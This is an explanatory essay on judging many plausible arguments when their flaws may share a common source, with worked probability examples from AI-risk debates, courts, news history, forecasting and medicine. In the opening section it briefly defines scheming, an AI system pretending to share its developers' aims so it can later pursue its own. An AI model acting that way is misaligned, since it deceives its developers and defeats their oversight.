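# How to weigh many plausible arguments when their flaws may share a source

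## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

A person who starts reading about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence soon finds more arguments than they can check. *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives ten arguments that AI might cause human extinction or take away most of people's influence over the future. *Taxonomy of AI risk counterarguments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects dozens of opposing positions, any one of which, if true, would make the worry unnecessary. These include the claims that superhuman AI will not arrive, or not for a very long time, that it could not take over the world or would not want to, that people will make it safe before it can, and that a takeover would be welcome.

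Many of the arguments depend on contested points of computer science, economics or philosophy, so nobody can settle them all in an evening. But a reader can go down one of the lists and look for a flaw in each argument, and will often find none. An argument in which the reader has found no flaw is a *plausible argument*, even if it has one. Ten plausible arguments make a strong case if each could fail only for a reason of its own, but they may be worthless together if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption.

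Three terms come up throughout the AI debate. *Existential Risk* follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Scheming is when an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can later pursue its own.

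The two lists do not represent two opposing camps. Katja Grace, the main author of the AI Impacts list, had already described gaps in the central argument that AI is dangerous in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). An AI researcher answered the ten arguments with *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, but said in the same post that the risk was real, though distant enough that work on both AI's abilities and its safety should continue. People can think an argument has failed, meaning that a premise is false or the inference does not hold, and still accept its conclusion.

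### Why an argument counts as evidence

It isn't obvious that a plausible argument should change anyone's mind. Evidence usually means a new fact, such as a footprint or a test result, and many arguments contain none. One of the ten arguments on the AI Impacts list starts from humanity's dominance over other animals, which every reader already knew about. If the conclusion follows from things the reader already knew, it's unclear what the reader gains from the argument.

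The standard theory of rational belief makes this puzzle sharper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes beliefs as having degrees, called credences, from 0 to 1. Credences change when new evidence rules out possibilities, and they must obey the laws of probability, one of which gives every logical truth a credence of 1. Someone who fully met this standard would immediately see everything that followed from what they knew, so no argument could teach them anything.

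Real people are not like this, and the encyclopedia gives Einstein as an example. By 1915 astronomers had known for at least fifty years that the point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun was shifting at a rate that Newton's theory did not explain. Einstein calculated that his new theory of gravity implied the shift, and he rightly became more confident in the theory, although he had made no new observation. He had learned of a connection between the theory and facts he already had. Philosophers call this logical learning.

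Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, builds on an idea of Ian Hacking's to develop a version of the theory that allows for it. In this version, a person's credences should range over the possibilities the person has not yet ruled out, some of which may be contradictory. Suppose a logic student wants to know whether a formula is true in every case. The formula has two component sentences, so a table of four rows covers all the ways they can be true or false. Before filling in the table, the student is reasonably unsure. As each row comes out true, the student can reasonably grow more confident, and the fourth row settles the question. The student has learned something without finding out anything about the world beyond the page. For Pettigrew, a person learns by ruling out possibilities, whether through reasoning or observation.

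On this account, readers who are short of time need not be irrational if they leave most of a long list of arguments unchecked. Pettigrew argues that people have to reason only when the expected improvement in their decisions, or in the accuracy of their beliefs, is worth more than the effort. These readers still have to decide what to make of the arguments they haven't checked.

Philosophers still disagree about how this updating should work. Bas van Fraassen objected that one cannot let people be unsure of logical facts while holding them to laws of probability that demand certainty about those facts. Pettigrew responds by weakening those laws. John Earman's case of a physics student is harder. The first thing the student hears about relativity is that it accounts for Mercury's orbit. The student had no earlier credence in that connection to revise, yet rightly loses some confidence in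 Newton's theory. Many readers meet arguments about AI in the same way, with no earlier opinion on whether such an argument existed. But the disagreement is about which rule permits the change of mind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats both Einstein's change and the student's as correct.

Einstein had a derivation that he and others could check line by line, which the reader of a list of plausible arguments does not have. A plausible argument has only survived one reader's scrutiny, so the reader learns only that someone has produced an argument for the conclusion and that they see no flaw in it. This is informative to the extent that such arguments are easier to find for true conclusions than for false ones. Working out how informative it is requires a little probability.

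### Updating by odds

The probability of a claim, in the sense needed here, is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how confident someone is that the claim is true. Odds compare the probability that it is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. The University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* gives the equation that connects them:

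odds after the observation = likelihood ratio × odds before it

Suppose one patient in five has a disease, and a test comes out positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. Before the test, the odds that a patient is sick are 1 to 4. A positive result is three times as probable in a sick patient as in a healthy one, so the likelihood ratio is 3, and multiplying the odds by it gives 3 to 4. *Introduction to Bayes’ rule odds form* converts these same odds to a probability by dividing 3 by the total of 7. The result is about 43%, so the patient is still more likely to be well than sick.

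A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds of a claim unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. The same ratio changes people's probabilities by different amounts depending on where they start. A ratio of 2 takes someone from 50% to 67%, but takes someone at 99% only to about 99.5%.

When a reader examines an argument and finds no flaw, that result is the observation. Suppose a reader thinks they would have an 80% chance of meeting an argument for AI being dangerous in which they could find no flaw if AI is dangerous, and a 40% chance if it is not, since clever people can make a decent case for many false things. The likelihood ratio is then 2. Nobody can measure these percentages, and they depend on the reader. A specialist who catches most bad arguments learns more from finding no flaw than a beginner does.

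### Six arguments, naively multiplied

A reader who starts at even odds and then sees six such arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, doubles the odds six times and ends at 64 to 1, a probability of more than 98%. Together the arguments look close to decisive, although none of them is strong on its own. Even a sceptic who started at 1% would end at about 39%.

The multiplication is correct on one condition, which is *conditional independence*: given whether the conclusion is true, learning how one argument fares gives no information about how another fares. If H is the conclusion and E₁ and E₂ are the observations that two arguments look sound, the condition is

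P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

where the upright bar means "given", and the same must hold when H is false. The word "given" matters. Two good thermometers in one room will agree because both respond to the temperature, and that kind of agreement does no harm. The trouble comes if both hang above the same radiator. Then they agree for a reason that has nothing to do with the temperature of the room, and the second reading adds little to the first. In general, the second argument deserves only the likelihood ratio that it still has once the reader knows how the first one turned out. If it was bound to look good whenever the first did, that ratio is 1.

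*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) describes a court case in which an expert witness skipped this step. Sally Clark, a British mother, was accused of murdering her two babies. The expert, Roy Meadow, squared the chance of one cot death, 1 in 8,500, to get 1 in 73 million for two. This assumes that a family that has had one cot death is no more likely to have another, but it may well be, because siblings share genes and a home. Meadow also wrongly presented the result as the chance that Clark was innocent, which ignores how rare it is for a mother to murder two children.

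The same arithmetic appears in the AI debate. A commenter on *Taxonomy of AI risk counterarguments* counted about fifty counterarguments, gave each a 1% chance of being true, and calculated a 39.5% chance that at least one is true. That is right if the fifty are independent. If they are either all true or all false, the chance is 1%, and if no two can be true at once, it is 50%. Each counterargument has a 1% chance in all three cases, so the differences come only from how the counterarguments are related, which the commenter's figure doesn't account for.

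Readers of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, the LessWrong copy of the AI Impacts list, discussed how to poll people about the arguments. One reader considered asking for a likelihood ratio for each argument but decided against it because the ratios are not conditionally independent. AI Impacts similarly warns that the arguments often do not rest on independent evidence, and that some of them use different concepts to describe the same causal route to the same catastrophe.

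A cruder problem is that the result depends on how arguments are counted, and AI Impacts admits that a "line of reasoning" is a vague thing to count. If someone words one argument in two ways and gives each version a ratio of 2, the second version doubles the odds without adding any information. At that rate, fifty counterarguments outweigh ten arguments by a factor of about a trillion, purely because the sceptics' list is longer.

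### Separate flaws and shared flaws

On the afternoon of 7 November 1918, someone in an American city could have bought several newspapers and read in most of them that the First World War was over. The fighting continued for four more days. The Baron's *Reuters and the False Armistice of 7 November 1918* traces the mistake to a German wireless message, which announced that German forces would stop firing that afternoon so that a delegation could cross the lines to discuss an armistice. The ceasefire was meant for one stretch of the front, but officers who intercepted the message thought it was general. Their misreading reached the American embassy in Paris, and a naval attaché in Paris sent the news to an American admiral at Brest. The admiral told Roy Howard, the president of the United Press news agency, who cabled New York. United Press then sent the story to hundreds of papers.

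A reader who also had the British papers might have felt surer still, because their report seemed to be independent confirmation. It came from Reuters, a different agency with an excellent reputation, and said the armistice was signed at 2.30, while Howard's cable said eleven in the morning. But Reuters had the story from the American naval authorities in London, who had been misled by a telegram that probably came from the embassy in Paris. Howard had meanwhile added his Paris manager's name to the cable, according to American Heritage's *An Early Armistice* (2026), so that a report from Brest looked like one from Paris.

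The misread message was a *shared flaw*, an error from a common source that defeats everything depending on that source. For arguments, a *common source* may be an assumption, a method, a community or a search from which several of them come. If one newspaper had misspelled a general's name, that would have been a *separate flaw*, which spoils one report and gives no information about the rest. Buying a hundred newspapers is good protection against misspellings, but it was no protection against the misread message. A source outside the chain could have helped. The rival Associated Press was such a source, and it could not confirm the story and denied it. According to The New York Sun's *A False Armistice*, an angry crowd attacked the agency's offices.

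An assumption shared by ten arguments can be hard to find, because it may not appear among the stated premises of any of them.

That leaves the reader of the two lists with three questions. How strongly do the arguments together support the conclusion, once the reader allows for what they share? Why are there so many of them, given that people may find many arguments for a conclusion because it is true, but also because many able people looked for them? And what should the reader conclude when some of them fail? *Updating on bad arguments* points out that hearing a bad argument for a view is some evidence against the view, if there was a reasonable chance of hearing a good one. But if one argument out of ten fails, the other nine may be unaffected or may all fail too, depending on whether its flaw was separate or shared.

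## How shared flaws limit what many arguments can show

In 2013 Jonah Sinick, a mathematician who had worked as an analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that many weak arguments are a better guide than one strong one. Sinick used to look for a single strong argument on each important question, including the risk from AI, but kept changing position as new evidence came in. Sinick noticed that people whose views held up better relied on many weak arguments for the same conclusion.

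Sinick's main example was the claim, supported by six arguments, that studying a quantitative subject at university raises expected earnings. One argument was that graduates in such subjects earn more on average, and another was that the degree signals intelligence to employers. Each argument has a reasonable reply. For example, people who choose engineering might have earned more whatever they studied. If each reply has an even chance of defeating its argument, and the six outcomes are independent, the chance that all six arguments fail is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%.

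This is the chance that none of the six arguments supports the claim, not the chance that the claim is false. An argument that survives its reply may still be weak. Sinick was about 90% confident in the claim.

Sinick also admitted that the six were not really independent. The difficulty of getting good grades in quantitative courses counts against two of them. One argument appealed to conventional wisdom, which probably rests on the same earnings figures as the first. A commenter objected that the first two, that quantitative graduates earn more and that well-paid jobs need quantitative skills, were barely distinct. Another gave the example of someone who knows little about nutrition and reads one book in favour of low-carbohydrate diets. The reader learns many arguments, but anything that casts doubt on the author weakens all of them.

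In reply to comments, Sinick guessed that when careful people go wrong with this method, it is usually because one selection effect lies behind all their weak arguments. Suppose an investor favours a start-up because its sector is growing, colleagues like the sector, the plan looks good, and impressive people are joining. All four arguments could come from a bubble that neither the investor nor the colleagues have noticed. The bubble is making the sector grow, the excitement has coloured the investor's view of the plan, and the impressive people are joining because everyone is.

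### The floor under joint failure

A short formula shows what this does to Sinick's calculation. Let *c* be the probability that the arguments have a shared flaw. Let *f* be the probability that an argument fails for a reason of its own when there is no shared flaw, and assume that these separate failures are independent. All *n* arguments can then fail in two ways. With probability *c* the shared flaw exists and defeats them together. With probability 1 − *c* it doesn't exist, and each argument has to fail separately, which has probability *fⁿ*. So

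P(all *n* fail) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*fⁿ*

The table keeps Sinick's even chance of separate failure and adds a 20% chance of a shared flaw.

| Number of arguments | All fail, no shared flaw possible | All fail, 20% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 25% | 40% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 30% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 20.0% |

The chance that all six arguments fail is 21%, and adding more arguments cannot bring the chance of total failure below 20%. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the possible shared flaw also makes each individual argument more likely to fail. But lowering *f* to 0.375, which gives each argument an even chance of failing overall again, only reduces the chance that all six fail to 20.2%.

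A reader with six arguments therefore gains little from a seventh, which lowers the chance that they all fail from about 21.3% to 20.6%. If the reader instead investigates the shared assumption and halves the chance that it is wrong, the chance that all six fail drops to about 11%. A single argument with a 10% chance of failing is safer than any number of weak arguments that have a 20% chance of a shared flaw.

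The same equation appears in cryptography. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) discusses a test that encryption software uses to check whether a large number is prime. Each round detects a non-prime at least three-quarters of the time, so the chance that one passes *k* independent rounds is at most 4⁻ᵏ. Engineers repeat the test until the chance of a mistake is below 2⁻¹²⁸. But every round runs on the same computer, and a cosmic ray that flips a bit in its memory can make the program accept every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the chance of this at about 2.6 in ten trillion over a month, which is more than a trillion trillion times the engineers' target. Further rounds can't reduce this risk, but memory that detects and corrects its own errors can.

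### How many independent arguments a set is worth

The shared-flaw formula treats the common error as all or nothing, but often the arguments, or the people making them, only tend to go wrong together. Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if one source's errors have no linear relationship to another's and 1 if they have a perfect positive one.

Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity, and their errors all have the same variance (the average squared error) of σ². If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average of the estimates has an error variance of σ²/*n*. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, less cancels, and the variance of the average is σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]/*n*. The number of independent estimates that would do equally well is therefore

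effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Applied to arguments, this is the *effective number of arguments*, the number of independent arguments that would carry as much information as the correlated set. At a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, five arguments carry as much information as 2.3 independent ones, and twenty carry as much as 3.0. Adding more arguments never raises the effective number above 1/ρ, which here is 3.3.

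The result goes back to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* by Clemen and Winkler (1985), who called such upper bounds "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) call the result "surprising" in the full title of *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, which also says that the paper supplies the intuition for it. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds the same limit of 1/ρ for experts who report probabilities.

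Correlations between real experts can be much higher than 0.3. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) traces them largely to the overlapping information that experts work from. It describes a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell each year, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their forecasts. It also cites correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. By the formula, a correlation of 0.60 would make the thirteen people at *Time* worth 1.6 independent forecasters. That estimate may be too low, because good forecasters also agree when they are right, like the two thermometers in one room. The harm comes from correlation between their errors, and measuring that requires questions with known answers.

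Developers often ask several language models to grade a piece of work and treat their agreement as a sign that the grade is right. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human readers counted as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case on average. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same quality.

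Human readers also disagree about some of those sentence pairs, so the models may sometimes have shared a defensible reading rather than a mistake. But Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

Using judges from different companies doesn't help much either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models pick the better of two responses to a prompt. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their effective number was 1.4 independent judges. A mixed panel of eleven stronger and weaker models had an effective number of 3.8. But the majority vote of the three leading models was right more often, 93.3% of the time against 91.5% for the mixed panel. The effective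 number measures how much the judges' errors overlap, and good judges with similar errors can still be right more often than a varied group that includes poor judges.

Nobody can check arguments about the future of AI against known answers, so nobody can measure ρ for them. A reader can only try different values of ρ and see how much the conclusion changes.

An average correlation can also understate the risk from a shared flaw. In the example with a 20% chance of a shared flaw and an even chance of separate failure, the correlation between any two arguments' failures is only one-sixth. By the formula, twenty such arguments are worth 4.8 independent ones. Each has a 60% chance of failing, so 4.8 independent ones would all fail about 9% of the time. The true figure is 20% because, although the correlation is low on average, all twenty fail whenever the shared flaw is present. Hossain and colleagues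 found a related problem in their judges: when errors were concentrated in a smaller group of judges, the measured correlation could fall while the majority's decisions became less reliable.

### When agreement is too complete

So far, extra arguments have been useless at worst. Under some conditions they weaken the case, even though each of them looks good.

Gunn and colleagues show this with police line-ups. Drawing on earlier experiments, they assume that a witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty, and about 13% of the time if not. They then add a 1% chance that the police have run the line-up badly, for instance by choosing volunteers who look nothing like the description. In a badly run line-up, 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or innocent. Starting from even odds, if every witness picks the suspect, the probability of guilt rises with the first three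 witnesses, peaks just short of 95%, and then falls with each additional one. If only one line-up in ten thousand is faulty, the peak comes at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are still weaker evidence than three.

Arguments can behave the same way. Suppose each argument for a conclusion has a 90% chance of looking plausible to the reader if the conclusion is true, and a 50% chance if it is false. Add a 1% chance that all of them will look plausible whatever the truth, perhaps because they rest on a mistaken assumption that the reader also holds. If all *n* arguments look plausible, their joint likelihood ratio is

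(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5ⁿ)

| Arguments, all plausible | Ratio if independent | Ratio with the 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 34 | 21 |
| 9 | 198 | 33 |
| 12 | 1,157 | 28 |
| 20 | about 127,000 | 13 |
| 50 | about 6 trillion | 1.5 |

The ratio peaks at about 33 with nine arguments and falls to 13 with twenty. A reader who started at even odds would be 97% confident after nine arguments and 93% confident after twenty.

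The ratio stops rising because the bottom of the fraction cannot fall below 0.01. If the conclusion is false, twenty arguments for it would all look plausible by ordinary luck only about once in a million times, so the 1% possibility is almost certainly the reason they do. The top keeps shrinking because even a true conclusion has some arguments that look bad. About two in twenty should, and without the 1% possibility, the chance that none do is only 12%. Including that possibility raises the top to roughly 0.13, and dividing by 0.01 gives the ratio of 13. With enough arguments, the top also falls to nearly 0.01, and the reader learns almost nothing about the conclusion.

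In this example, if one argument looked bad, the other nineteen would be far more convincing, because that would rule out the possibility that every argument looks plausible whether or not it is sound. Real cases are rarely so clear-cut, since a source that misleads the reader most of the time could still produce an occasional argument that looks bad.

Whether the ratio falls depends on the details of the model. If every argument for a true conclusion were certain to look plausible, the ratio would rise towards 100 and never fall. Gunn and colleagues describe two other exceptions. If the hidden fault is more common when the conclusion is true, evidence of the fault is also some evidence for the conclusion. And if the faulty process still responds a little to the truth, confidence drops at first but recovers once there is enough data.

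Regardless of those details, a likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the probability of the same observation when the conclusion is false. If there is a 1% chance that a false conclusion would come with a full set of plausible arguments, the ratio can't exceed 100, and if the chance is 10%, it can't exceed 10. For a controversial claim with many able defenders, 10% doesn't seem too high.

Gunn and colleagues see an ancient precedent in the Sanhedrin, the Jewish high court, which tried most capital cases with 23 judges. According to the Talmud, if the judges unanimously found a defendant guilty, the defendant went free. In Gunn and colleagues' model, a unanimous verdict is weaker evidence of guilt than a divided one, although they admit that judges who talk to each other aren't independent. The Talmud gives a different reason for the rule, which is that the court had to postpone sentencing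 until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence.

### Chains and lists

Dependence between claims may or may not weaken a case, depending on whether the conclusion needs all of them to be true or only one.

If an outcome depends on a chain of five steps, every step has to hold. If each step has a probability of 0.6 and the steps are independent, the outcome has a probability of 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If the steps either all hold or all fail, it is 60%. When an outcome can come about by any of five routes on a list, only one has to work. If each route has a probability of 0.2 and the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the routes either all work or all fail, it is 20%.

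| | Independent | Stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of five steps at 0.6 each | 8% | 60% |
| List of five routes at 0.2 each | 67% | 20% |

Someone who wrongly assumes independence in these examples will underrate the chain and overrate the list by enough to reverse their ranking. A sceptic can multiply the probabilities of the steps in an opponent's chain as if they were independent and get a number near zero, while an advocate can treat a list of routes to disaster as independent and get a number near one. Joe Carlsmith and Nate Soares, who both write about AI risk, disagree partly over whether the case for danger is a chain or a list.

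Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a chain is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have held. If the first step has a probability of 0.6, and each of the four later steps has a probability of 0.9 once the ones before it have held, the whole chain has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9⁴, or 39%. For a list of alternative routes, each probability must instead assume that the earlier routes have failed. If the first route has a probability of 0.2, and each of the four later routes has a probability of 0.1 once the ones before it have failed, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9⁴, or about 48%.

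These conditional probabilities are hard to estimate. To judge the fourth step of a chain, a person has to imagine a world where the first three steps are true, along with whatever made them true. Someone who finds the whole chain unlikely may keep picturing the present world and give every step a low probability, which counts the same doubt several times.

Some limits hold however the claims are related. A chain can't be more probable than its weakest step, so if one step has a probability of one in a thousand, the whole chain has at most that. A list is at least as probable as its strongest route, and a bad route doesn't weaken the good ones unless they share its flaw.

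### Capping one line of reasoning

Readers seldom know *c* or ρ, so they need a rule that works without them. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, proposed one in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), which lists Sinick's idea among its predecessors. Sequence thinking means building a single model of the decision, making a best guess at each question in it and accepting whatever follows. Cluster thinking means looking at the decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and weighing their conclusions against each other. Even a calculation with a long chain of steps counts as only one of these perspectives.

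Karnofsky gives the example of choosing between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus and one that funds research towards space colonisation. A sequence thinker might estimate how much good each does per dollar, cut the figure for space research heavily because it is so speculative, and still choose space research because the possible benefit is so large. A cluster thinker would note that the calculation favours space research but is very uncertain. They would choose vaccination because expert opinion, the quality of the organisation and the record of similar charities all favour it.

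The important part of the rule is that it caps the weight a very uncertain argument can get, which Karnofsky calls sandboxing. A very uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than if it had concluded 10 times. This can look like a refusal to accept where an argument leads, especially because a cluster thinker may give an argument little weight without finding a flaw in it.

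Suppose a line of reasoning would favour a conclusion by 100,000 to 1 if its method were sound, but there is a 5% chance that the method is broken and would have favoured the conclusion anyway. Its likelihood ratio is then about 20. If the reasoning would have favoured the conclusion by only 10 to 1 with a sound method, the ratio would be about 7. Allowing for a broken method therefore reduces a 10,000-fold difference in strength to about a threefold one. A reader can discount an argument in this way without finding an error in it, because the discount is for errors the reader may have missed.

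But the 100,000 in Karnofsky's example is an amount of good, and the same reasoning doesn't cap that. If there is a 1% chance that one cause really is 100,000 times as promising as the other, that chance alone makes it 1,000 times as promising in expectation, which is still enough to decide the matter. To avoid this, a cluster thinker has to believe that enormous differences are very rare, so that larger claimed differences are less probable. Karnofsky gives a more formal version of the idea in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, and GiveWell's original post says that combining models in this way tends to limit how much the uncertain ones can affect a decision. Existential risk is a hard case for the rule because the stakes are enormous on almost any account and people disagree about the probabilities.

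Capping each perspective separately also doesn't correct for shared sources. Six perspectives, each capped at a likelihood ratio of 2, can still multiply to 64 if the reader treats them as independent. Sinick's investor had four modest reasons, each within any sensible cap, but they all came from the bubble. In the charity example, the expert opinion and the view that the vaccination charity is the better organisation might both come from that charity's reputation. The cap therefore has to apply to the combined weight of all perspectives that share a source. Karnofsky points towards this by advising people to ask whether arguments that use substantially different models reach the same conclusion.

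One reason Karnofsky gives for why long chains of reasoning fare badly under cluster thinking is that a single missing or badly misjudged step can make the conclusion far wrong. The economist Robin Hanson once set out ten conditions for it to be worth paying for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, and gave each a probability of between 50% and 80%. If each probability is right given that the earlier conditions hold, the probability that all ten hold is between 0.1% and 11%. But if one condition really has a probability of one in 100,000, or if Hanson left out an eleventh that is equally unlikely, the answer is wrong by a factor of at least 100, and checking the multiplication would not reveal the error.

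Still, Karnofsky thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because a chain of reasoning states its assumptions openly, so other people can challenge them. In GiveWell's post, he recommends it for generating ideas and understanding a subject, and cluster thinking for the final choice. He also says he underrated several chains that seemed naive, including the case for worrying about global catastrophic risks, until he learned how much work others had put into checking their steps. That checking lowers *c* in the shared-flaw formula, whereas adding more arguments from the same source doesn't change it.

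## When a variety of arguments gives protection

Some teachers of theology used to admit that the traditional proofs of God's existence failed as proofs, but still offered them as pointers to the truth. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre objected in 1959 that "three fallacious arguments are no better than one". Antony Flew agreed in *God and Philosophy* (1966), adding that if one leaky bucket won't hold water, that is "no reason to think that ten can".

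But ten leaky buckets can hold water if they fit tightly inside one another and their holes don't line up. Flew's remark doesn't take into account where the holes are.

Richard Swinburne, in the second edition of *The Existence of God* (2004), quotes both philosophers and replies that they treat every argument as an attempted proof. Their complaint is fair if each argument has a false premise, since combining such arguments proves nothing. But some arguments fail as proofs only because they are incomplete. Neither "All students have long hair" nor "Smith is a student" proves on its own that Smith has long hair, but the two together do.

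Most arguments outside mathematics aren't attempts at proof. In Swinburne's example of a murder case, Smith has blood on his hands, stood to gain from Mrs Jones's death, and was near the scene when it happened. None of these facts alone makes it probable that Smith killed her, but together they may. Swinburne calls an argument a good C-inductive argument if its premises make the conclusion more probable than it would otherwise be, and he thinks most arguments for God's existence are of this kind. He proposes to take them one at a time and ask how much each adds to or subtracts from the force of those before it.

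That question matters in the murder case too. Suppose Smith was Mrs Jones's nephew, lived in her house and found the body. Even if he was innocent, he would have been near the scene, stood to inherit, and got blood on his hands trying to help her. The clues of blood, money and location seem to have little in common, but this one innocent explanation accounts for all three, so they could all mislead us together.

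### Two kinds of variety

According to the *variety-of-evidence thesis* in philosophy of science, more diverse evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Claveau and Grenier test it in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* with a mathematical model in which evidence can vary in two ways.

Two reports have *unreliability independence* if most of the reasons one might be wrong don't apply to the other. A second experiment by the same team on a different machine has some of this independence from the first, and an experiment by another team on another machine has more. Even then, both teams may rely on the same mistaken background theory.

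Two reports have *testable-aspect independence* if they concern different consequences of the hypothesis. If the climate is warming faster than expected, both the Canadian Prairies and Eastern Europe will probably have warmer years, so a researcher can test the hypothesis in either region. These two consequences are only partly independent, because El Niño can warm both regions in the same year.

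Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found in 2002 that varied evidence can be weaker than repeated evidence from one source. In their model, an instrument is either reliable or gives results at random. Suppose it has a 10% chance of being reliable, in which case it is always right, and otherwise comes up positive 20% of the time whatever the truth. Starting from even odds, two positive results from one such instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis to 79%, but one positive result from each of two independent instruments raises it only to 71%. An instrument that gives results at random would seldom come up positive twice, so the repeated result is evidence that the instrument works.

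Claveau objected that an instrument with a hidden fault is more likely to make the same mistake every time. If an unreliable instrument is stuck on one answer, with the same 20% chance that the answer is positive, a second reading from it adds no information. Two positive readings then raise the probability to only 61% if they come from one instrument, but still to 71% if they come from two. Arguments that share a false assumption are more like the stuck instrument, because the assumption pushes each of them towards the same conclusion.

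### When more varied evidence confirms less

The thesis still fails in some cases when the unreliable instrument is stuck on one result instead of giving random ones. An invented medical case shows why, using the numbers from one of Claveau and Grenier's examples. Two antibodies each appear in 33% of people with a disease and 1% of people without it. Within each group, having one antibody doesn't change the chance of having the other. A laboratory has a 75% chance of being reliable, an 8.25% chance of being stuck on positive and a 16.75% chance of being stuck on negative. Before any testing, the patient has a 50% chance of having the disease.

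A positive result for one of two antibodies raises the probability of disease to 79%. Repeating the test is bound to give the same result, so the probability stays at 79%. If the laboratory instead tests for the other antibody and finds that too, the probability falls to 67%.

Let *r* be the chance that the laboratory is reliable, *b* the chance that it is stuck on positive, *p* the chance that a sick person has a given antibody, and *q* the chance that a healthy person has it. The likelihood ratios for two positive results are

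same antibody twice: (*rp* + *b*) / (*rq* + *b*) = 3.7

both antibodies: (*rp*² + *b*) / (*rq*² + *b*) = 2.0

Even a sick person has both antibodies only about 11% of the time, but a laboratory stuck on positive always reports both. The probability that the laboratory is stuck therefore rises from 8% to 39% after the first positive result, and to 67% after a second for a different antibody.

Sending the second sample to another laboratory, with independent faults, makes a much bigger difference.

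| Probability of disease after two positive results | Same antibody twice | Both antibodies |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory | 79% | 67% |
| Two independent laboratories | 94% | 93% |

In Claveau and Grenier's model, replacing one source with two fully independent ones always strengthens the evidence. Testing a second consequence instead of repeating the first weakens it if

*rpq* + *b*(*p* + *q* − 1) < 0

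This can happen only if *p* + *q* is less than 1, which means that the consequence is better at avoiding false alarms than at catching true cases. Such evidence isn't unusual. Claveau and Grenier cite a review of medical screening tests in which most of the tests that are better at one than the other are better at avoiding false alarms.

The reversal occurs in 28% of the model's possible settings when the sources share their reliability, and in 18% when they don't. These percentages aren't the chances of meeting it in practice, because some settings are more realistic than others. A small increase in the independence of two sources also sometimes weakens the evidence, although moving to full independence never does. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is a rule of thumb with many exceptions.

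A book that gives ten arguments on ten subjects is like one laboratory testing for ten antibodies, because all ten results depend on the same source. The range of subjects helps if the author is reliable, but it does little to show that the author is reliable. A reader who worries about the author's judgement would learn more from someone with different assumptions, even if that person discussed only one of the ten subjects.

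Scientists can make the same mistake with their own theories. The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt calls a result robust if several independent methods lead to it. In 1981 he warned of *illusory robustness*, where the methods only seem independent. One of his examples was group selection, in which a trait spreads because it helps some groups outlast others. Many mathematical models led to the conclusion that this would rarely matter. But when the biologist Michael Wade compared the models in 1978, he found that although they differed in many details, they shared several assumptions that were unfavourable to group selection, and these assumptions produced their conclusion. Wade had also found strong effects of group selection in experiments on flour beetles.

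### Safety arguments with two legs

Engineers who have to show that a dangerous machine is safe sometimes build a *multi-legged argument*, in which each leg is a separate argument for the same safety claim. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) describes an example from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where the question was how often the software in the reactor's primary protection system might fail when needed. One leg was about the quality of the process that had produced the software. The other was about the finished product, which engineers examined by analysing the code and running tests.

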